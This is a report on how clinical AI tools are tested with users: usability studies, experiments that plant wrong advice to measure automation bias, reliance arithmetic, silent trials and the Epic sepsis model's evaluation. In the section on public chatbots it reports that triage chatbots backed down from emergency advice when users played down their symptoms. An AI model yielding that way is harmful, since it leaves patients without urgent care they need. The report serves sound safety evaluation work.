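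One of those critical tasks was to check the severity of an alarm and the patient's breathing rate. The success rate was 73%, so six of the 22 nurses failed. Oh and colleagues attribute errors of this kind to the colours. The nurses' previous system showed severity in red, yellow and cyan, and the new one uses red, flashing yellow and plain yellow, so plain yellow apparently moved from the middle level to the lowest. They expect training and practice to reduce the errors. Under the FDA's approach, six failures on a critical task would need an explanation and probably a change to the screen, whatever the target was.

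Only 10 of the 22 nurses could set the thresholds for the cardiac arrest alarms, because the settings button was hard to see. This task was not on the list of critical tasks, although a threshold set too high could keep a true alarm from sounding.

The test also showed almost nothing about how nurses would use the AI's predictions. All 22 nurses found the score on the screen, but none of the 18 tasks involved a wrong score or a decision about the patient's care. A nurse could pass every task and still neglect a visibly worsening patient by trusting a score of 12.

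### The arithmetic of 15 users

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users. Each user avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, so all 15 avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^15. The chance that it shows up at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^15

This chance is 79% for a problem that affects one user in ten and 14% for one that affects one in a hundred. The table lists the chance for other sample sizes.

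| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 45 users | 300 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 90% | over 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 36% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 26% |

By the same formula, if 15 users make no errors on a task, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, 15 users would still all avoid errors 5% of the time. To lower that bound to 1%, a maker would need about 300 users without a single error. Israelski estimates that a study with the statistical power of a clinical trial would take hundreds or thousands of participants.

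The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used one piece of software. Samples of 15 from that group found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that the 60 people had run into. A problem affecting one user in a thousand would probably not have been among them, so missing it would not have lowered these percentages.

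The FDA replies that validation testing is "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Its purpose is to find the part of the interface that causes an error and improve it. The FDA also points out that users differ and nobody knows *p* before the test, so a statistically correct sample size would be extremely hard to calculate.

This defence of the method works well for something like the infusion pump's start key. Once a nurse has explained the mistake, the designers can fix the key without knowing whether 10% or 30% of nurses would make the same mistake. The defence is weaker when the tool gives advice. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may have read the screen correctly, and there may be nothing in the interface to fix. Whether the tool does more good than harm then depends on how often doctors accept wrong doses, and a test with 15 users is too small to estimate that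 usefully.

### Planting wrong outputs

A test of an AI tool may not give users a chance to make the most important error, which is missing a mistake by the model. If the model errs in 5% of cases and each participant sees ten cases, about 60% of participants will see no model errors (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Of 15 nurses, about six would see one. Even if all six caught it, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

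Testers therefore have to plant wrong outputs. They cannot plant every possible one, so Davis, Forton and Henry (2026), in *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar*, suggest choosing representative examples from each category of output, as testers already do with alarms. For the sepsis alert, testers would need to plant at least a false alarm and a low score for a patient who is clearly ill.

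Deciding how many errors to plant is harder. At a realistic error rate of 5%, a session with one planted error needs 20 cases, which would take two hours and 20 minutes at seven minutes a case. Planting more errors yields more data from each participant, but participants also learn that the tool is unreliable. After one glaring mistake they may check everything, in which case the test will understate automation bias and may overstate the under-reliance that would occur on a ward. Testers can reduce this problem by analysing each participant's first planted error separately.

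In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a screen of supposed AI recommendations and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, before and after seeing the advice. The researchers, not an AI, had written the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. They accepted this high error rate to get more data. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

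Testers also have to decide what to tell participants about the system. Warning them that some recommendations are wrong would make them look for errors, while unqualified praise would encourage more trust than a careful hospital would want. Festor and colleagues told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively. They waited until the end to reveal that the advice was invented. For a real product, the most defensible briefing is probably the one customers will receive, for the same reason that participants' training should match customers' training.

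The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. That figure is generous because doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and no senior doctor was there to show whether one would have caught the error. On the stricter count, 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

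Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. A maker that listed explanations as a safeguard in its risk table would have reason to doubt that they work as one.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they tested were extreme overdoses and underdoses, which may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. They had first piloted the cases with other doctors, who agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" 93% of the time, according to the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Researchers need that agreement to establish what counts as an error, but requiring it also favours errors that doctors can recognise, because a subtle error that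 most doctors would miss is likely to fail the pilot.

One way to avoid this problem is to use a real model's own mistakes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients and found that its advice was significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions with the system's actual advice, so the errors were as subtle or as obvious as the system had made them. The mix of cases was still far from ordinary, because a physician who always followed the advice would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time.

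### A test of general-purpose AI with users

Chatbot users write their own questions, so testers cannot list all the tasks in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement methods, tried to deal with this in a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts (model testing), with people trying to make them break their rules (red teaming) and with people using them for ordinary purposes (field testing).

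The field testers looked up a television series while trying to avoid spoilers, planned a meal around their dietary needs, or planned a trip. They chatted for as long as they liked, then filled in a questionnaire about the accuracy of the information, their trust in the application, and whether they would act on its answers. Annotators assessed the dialogues separately. NIST (2025) combined the results into risk scores out of 10 and published three examples.

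| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trips) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B (television) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications' scores are not comparable, because each application did a different task. Within each row, scores varied widely with the kind of testing. The television application scored worst with ordinary users, and the meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts. Some of those prompts were odd, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The three kinds of testing also draw on partly different questions, so the presence of users does not fully explain the gaps.

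In the field tests of the meal planner, the users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators' assessments gave 3.56. Users may have overlooked faults that the annotators saw, but the scores cannot show whether they did, because the two groups answered different questions. No one had to cook the meal or take the trip. NIST states in its *ARIA Program Overview* that the programme is not designed for operational or certification testing. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type.

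### What happens outside the session

More realistic tests do not always reveal more errors. Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues (2024), in *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity*, had 30 doctors and nurses test a pain monitor in two ways. In the simple version, participants looked at screenshots and told an observer what they would do. In the realistic version, they behaved as they would at work. They made 17 errors in the simple version and 14 in the realistic one, with the same number of severe errors in each. The researchers think this similarity may be because the tasks mostly involved interpreting a display. A maker could probably use a simple test to learn whether doctors understand a score of 30%, but would need a much busier setting to learn whether a nurse with six patients notices the alert.

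Both versions were laboratory sessions, and participants who know they are being watched probably take more care than usual. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had no time pressure. The nurses in Wan and colleagues' study worked in a quiet room with one pump, whereas critical care patients often have more than six running at once, according to *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface*. Few testers recruit people at the end of a night shift. These conditions probably make a tool look safer than it is. However, participants' unfamiliarity with the tool makes it look less safe, because some errors they make in the first hour will disappear within a week.

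An hour is also too short for trust to change much. A nurse will probably read the first sepsis alert, but may stop reading them after 200 alerts, of which 150 were false. A long run of correct advice could instead lead the nurse to trust the tool and stop checking it. Testers could retest the same people after they have used the tool for a few months. The FDA also allows tests during actual use where simulation is inadequate, but cautions that participants in clinical studies generally get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

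## Experiments that give operators right and wrong advice

A usability test with 15 nurses is too small to show how often people follow bad recommendations, or whether the benefit of good recommendations outweighs the harm from bad ones. Researchers estimate both in larger experiments in which they know whether each recommendation is correct.

### The design

Researchers collect cases with known answers and have operators judge them with and without advice. The researchers control whether the advice is right by writing it themselves or by choosing cases that a real model got right or wrong. Then they compare the judgements made with and without advice, separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

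*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial from January 2021, in which 22 physicians read 16 written cases. Half the physicians also saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. The correct diagnosis was on the list in eight cases and missing in the other eight.

With only 11 physicians in each group, one or two unusually good ones could distort the result. Researchers can avoid this by testing the same people with and without AI, but then people see each case twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, first unaided and then with a language model. Any improvement may have come partly from seeing the cases a second time.

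Other researchers ask operators for an answer, show them the advice, and then let them revise their answer. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction. However, operators who have already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than those who see the advice first.

### A model of reliance

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and operators accept 95% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Working alone, they would be right in 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 90% of the cases it gets wrong. Their unaided accuracy is

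0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.81

When the advice is right, the 95% who accept it are right. The other 5% use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99

When the advice is wrong, the 70% who accept it are wrong, and the other 30% are right 90% of the time:

0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

Joint accuracy is the average of these two results, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong:

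0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.27 ≈ 0.92

| | Cases the AI gets right | Cases the AI gets wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Operators with AI | 99% | 27% | 92% |

In 1,000 cases, operators make 190 errors alone and 82 with the AI. But 73 of those 82 are in the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, where operators alone would have made 10. If the AI tends to fail on one kind of patient, such as the very old, that group bears most of the remaining harm and is much worse off than without the AI. The AI prevents 171 errors and causes 63, so the hospital should not use it if the errors it causes are on average more than 2.7 times as harmful as the ones it prevents.

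The model assumes that operators who reject advice on a case are no better than average at judging that case, but people who know the answer are probably more likely to reject wrong advice. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice were right, accuracy on the AI's errors would be only 30%.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) analyses a similar model with a single rate of reliance for right and wrong advice. In the example, operators accept 92.5% of all advice. Applying that rate to every case gives a joint accuracy of about 89%, because it leaves out the operators' ability to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. An experiment needs to measure how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice separately.

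### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published one of the largest experiments of this kind in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each judged ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four versions of the display:

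- no AI;
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for stable ones. The researchers expressed the AI's effect as a percentage of the gap between the two groups' average ratings when participants worked without the AI. Suppose that unaided participants gave emergency patients an average of 7 and stable patients an average of 3, a gap of four points (invented figures). A 50% improvement would move a rating two points in the right direction. A 100% decline would move it four points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get the rating that a stable patient normally gets.

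The researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. On the invented scale, a 120% decline would take an emergency patient from 7 to 2.2, below the average stable patient. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

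These figures are the two ends of a range. Whether the tool would help nurses on average depends on how often its predictions are badly wrong. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and that they were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to it.

The experiment uses Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. The testers choose cases that range from easy to very hard, including some where the AI does badly, and measure how well people and AI perform together at each level. They plot this joint performance against difficulty and look for the point where it collapses, which they call brittleness. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help anticipate situations that nobody has tested. Ten cases give a rather sparse curve for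 that purpose, and the curve cannot reveal a kind of failure that none of the cases contain.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers drew from the experiment. Developers should test people and AI together, and do so across the whole range from strong to weak AI performance. The researchers concede that such tests need considerable expertise and are slower and more expensive than automated tests of the algorithm. Most of the laboratory's earlier tests had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers also advise against relying on patches for each failure a test reveals, because every test misses some failures. They would rather help operators notice and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

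### Explanations and experience

In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether showing clinicians the reason for an AI's prediction helps them notice a bad one. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap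 of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI help. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce this harm, even when they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. On these figures, biased predictions for about one patient in five would cancel the gain from the standard model without heatmaps.

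To use a heatmap as a safeguard, a clinician has to work out which part of the image influenced the model and then realise that it was irrelevant. Even when the AI is good, such explanations may not add much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

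Experience partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

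### Faulty advice from language models

The clinicians in Jabbour's study took part between April 2022 and January 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The models they saw were image classifiers, whereas a language model can argue for its answer in fluent prose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The trial tested access to a model but did not control whether its advice was right.

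*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the physicians got the model's unmodified advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

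That average includes the three cases without planted errors. If the physicians did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

Physicians in this trial who got faulty advice did worse than those who got good advice, but part of that difference may just be that good advice helped the second group. A claim of automation bias requires evidence that faulty advice made physicians do worse than they would have done on their own, and the trial cannot provide it because every group worked with AI.

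Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before they saw any AI advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a response from an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the response and could then change their own answer. The system used Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from April 2025.

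The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's responses. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They switched to the system's answer 64% of the time when only the system was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when only they were right.

Both figures depended heavily on whether physicians thought the citations supported the advice. They adopted correct advice in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. They resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the advice may have read its sources more generously. Still, checking the sources was the safeguard, and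 physicians who had just checked them abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the sources seemed to support a wrong one.

Newer models give wrong advice less often. On questions drawn from recent case reports, Chanda and colleagues' system was right 62% of the time with Llama 4 and 80% with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. In the reliance model, this higher AI accuracy raises joint accuracy. These figures don't measure how physicians respond to the remaining errors, which are probably harder to spot.

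### The public with a chatbot

People also influence the quality of a chatbot's advice, because they decide what to tell it. In a 2026 University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from spring 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

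When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so even someone who followed them perfectly would often have chosen wrongly. Their users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

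In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. Researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Users also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

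Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and how well they did in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did in it. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed much of the problem.

The study's data come from August to October 2024, and the researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, though they don't know whether users would benefit. *SIM-UT* (2026) provides some evidence on newer systems by testing medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but tended to back down when the user played down the symptom, for instance by saying it had "basically stopped". Better medical knowledge would not necessarily fix this, since the chatbots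 had already recognised the emergency. The users were simulated here too, so the test shows a way the chatbots can fail but not how often they would with real patients.

### Averages over many experiments

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI did better than roughly 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found similar differences: people with AI did 0.64 better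 than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone.

The reliance model explains how both results can be true. In the original example, joint accuracy (92%) is higher than the AI's own (90%). Suppose a new version of the AI is right in 98% of cases and the operators behave as before. Joint accuracy rises to 97.6%, far above what the operators achieve alone but slightly below the AI's own accuracy. The operators now reject more right advice than wrong advice because so much more of the advice is right. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that in the 2024 analysis, human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was already better.

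The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whether to give its nurses a sepsis alert should compare how nurses perform with and without it. The AI's score when tested alone matters only if the hospital would consider letting the AI act without nurses.

The results behind these averages vary widely, and about 93% of that variation reflects more than chance. The averages also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains where people and AI divided the work and where the AI gave explanations, but these are associations across very different experiments. Explanations could raise average performance by persuading people to accept right advice and still fail to protect them from wrong advice, as in Jabbour's experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*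 (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests combining explanations with feedback on whether each decision was right.

AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also left out experiments with simulated AI, such as that of Dratsch and colleagues. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite another 2026 meta-analysis, of people working with language models, which found possible benefits that depended on the task, but with considerable uncertainty.

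### Whether the experiments give the AI a realistic role

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that experiments like these tell us less than they seem to about clinical practice, and they include their own earlier work in the criticism. In the usual experiment, the AI does the same task as the clinician, who accepts or rejects its answer. They make four objections:

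- Clinicians often follow advice partly, or take an idea from it, which an accept-or-reject measure misses.
- The tool may have a different role in practice. A recommendation that appears after the doctor has entered the order will have little influence, however persuasive it was in the experiment.
- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's goal. A wrong diagnosis might prompt a test that reveals the right one.
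- Clinicians may find other uses for the tool, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

The bad results also appear in experiments without accept-or-reject choices, so those choices alone don't explain them. Bean's participants had open conversations and wrote their own answers. The Pakistani physicians could ignore the model, and they got credit for the next diagnostic steps they recommended as well as for the diagnosis. Their scores still fell with faulty advice, so any useful tests that the wrong suggestions prompted did not make up for the damage. The graders could not see what those tests would have found, though, so the third objection still partly holds. In working clinics in Kenya, more than half of a model's harmful recommendations ended up in the notes.

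The objection about roles is stronger. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* evaluated several ways of combining physicians with a model that reads chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. When the model read the X-rays first and physicians reviewed those with uncertain results, the combination was more accurate than either alone. An experiment that only showed physicians the model's answer would not have tested this arrangement.

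*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics of a chatbot with another role, preparing patients' referrals to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had its help. This is some evidence against wholesale copying in this role. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment. Changing the role does not always remove the risk of over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while the physician was still talking to the patient, and also reports a sign of it.

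An experiment's figures apply to the role it tested. If the hypothetical sepsis alert will reach a nurse who then calls a physician, testers should plant errors in that sequence rather than test a physician alone with a score and two buttons.

### Vignettes, students and error rates

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases. The Japanese ones contained only the patient's history and vital signs. A doctor seeing a real patient could also do an examination or order a test, and might discover that the advice was wrong, so vignettes may exaggerate the harm. But vignettes also leave out interruptions and tiredness, which probably make people check less. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Bean's participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache.

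Morey and colleagues relied on students, but this probably matters less than it first appears. They point to studies in which neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. Other evidence suggests that qualified nurses would do somewhat better than the students did. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and Tajima cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses assessing wounds in which longer experience also helped. Morey and colleagues' own experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show much about the difference.

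Unrealistic error rates are easier to correct for. Suppose a researcher tests the operators in the reliance model with wrong advice in half of the cases. The operators are right 85% of the time alone but only 63% of the time with the AI, so the tool looks dangerous. With wrong advice in 10% of cases, the same behaviour raises their accuracy from 81% to 92%. If the researcher reports results separately for right and wrong advice, readers can recalculate the average accuracy for any error rate.

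A realistic error rate would make these experiments much larger. To estimate a 70% acceptance rate to within five percentage points, researchers need about 320 decisions with wrong advice. They therefore need 640 decisions in total if half of the advice is wrong, and 3,200 if a tenth of it is. Chanda and colleagues used the system's own errors and had only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the system wrong. Physicians resisted the wrong advice in 65% of those decisions, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

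The recalculation works only if people would accept the same share of wrong advice when errors are rarer. Tajima reanalysed an experiment in which 466 crowdworkers predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They agreed with the model 64% of the time when it was right in half of the cases and 66% when it was right in 80%, so its accuracy hardly affected how much they relied on it. But they were laypeople with little at stake who used the model only briefly. If months of mostly correct advice make nurses less careful, the recalculated average will be too optimistic.

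## Silent trials and the logs of live systems

Researchers who prepare the cases for an experiment also decide how often the AI is wrong. On a ward, the error rate depends on the hospital's own patients, laboratories and record-keeping, so the hospital needs live data to measure it. In a silent trial, the hospital can run the model in the background before staff see the output, and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. Once the tool is in use, the hospital can check the logs for which alerts appeared, who opened them, and whether people accepted or overrode them.

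### Running a model unseen

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also call it a "shadow trial". To test the hypothetical sepsis alert this way, a hospital would fix the model version and connect it to the live records. Every 15 minutes the software would store each patient's score without showing it to anyone. Some months later, analysts would work out which patients had sepsis and when, and count the alerts that staff would have received at each possible threshold.

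A silent trial is fairly easy to approve because nobody sees the output, so nobody can rely on it too much. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that first ran its X-ray software in shadow mode and used the results to choose the settings and prepare the safety case. But practice varies widely, and there are no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

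Silent running exposes missing and late data that tests on stored records can hide. A blood sample drawn at 2:00 may not produce a result until 2:50, but a careless analysis of the finished record will treat the result as available at 2:00. Epic Systems, whose record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, also sells a widely used sepsis model. The revised version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied this version at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. The researchers excluded these patients and compared the sites at a sensitivity of 60%. At the University of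 Michigan, where the share was 30%, the model therefore gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis (0.60 × 0.70).

A hospital can also learn how many alerts to expect. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied a different sepsis model to past records from an emergency department in Akron, Ohio. At a low threshold, the model would have caught almost every case, an average of seven hours early, but staff would have received 147 alerts a day and screened about 47 alerts for each case of sepsis. The researchers recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients merit review.

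A silent trial cannot show whether a nurse would notice an alert, believe it or act on it. It also becomes harder to run once staff depend on a tool. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study already used Epic's original model for alerts, so the researchers could not run both it and the new model silently. They switched the alerts to the new model and kept the old one running in the background for comparison.

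### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

In the best-known evaluation of the original model, from 2021, University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations. The area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

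At a threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. Its positive predictive value was therefore about 12% (843 ÷ 6,971). If staff assessed each flagged patient once, at the first alert, they would have to assess about eight to find one with sepsis. Reassessing patients every time the score passed 6, to look for sepsis in the next four hours, would take 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

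Many of the 843 patients did not need the alert. The researchers counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. By that standard, clinicians had treated 660 of the 843 in time. Healthcare Innovation also reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which is enough to complete the table.

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
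|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Model raised no alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The model flagged 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated in time, but only 21% of the patients they did not treat in time, who most needed an alert. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom clinicians had not treated in time.

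The figure of 183 matters more than the area under the curve because it estimates how many patients the alert could have helped. A model can have a high area under the curve by giving high scores to patients who are already on antibiotics. The estimate is rough because some of the 660 might have benefited from even earlier treatment, and some of the 183 might have received antibiotics late even with an alert.

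### Epic's reply

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it did miss. The threshold also does not affect the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended.

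Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real time it would probably have identified 183 who might otherwise have been missed. This is a reasonable reading. Over the ten and a half months of the study, that is one such patient every day or two, with about 22 patients newly flagged each day. Whether the benefit justifies the extra work depends on how long each assessment takes and what the staff would otherwise be doing. The company also cited a study linking the system to lower mortality at a South Carolina health system.

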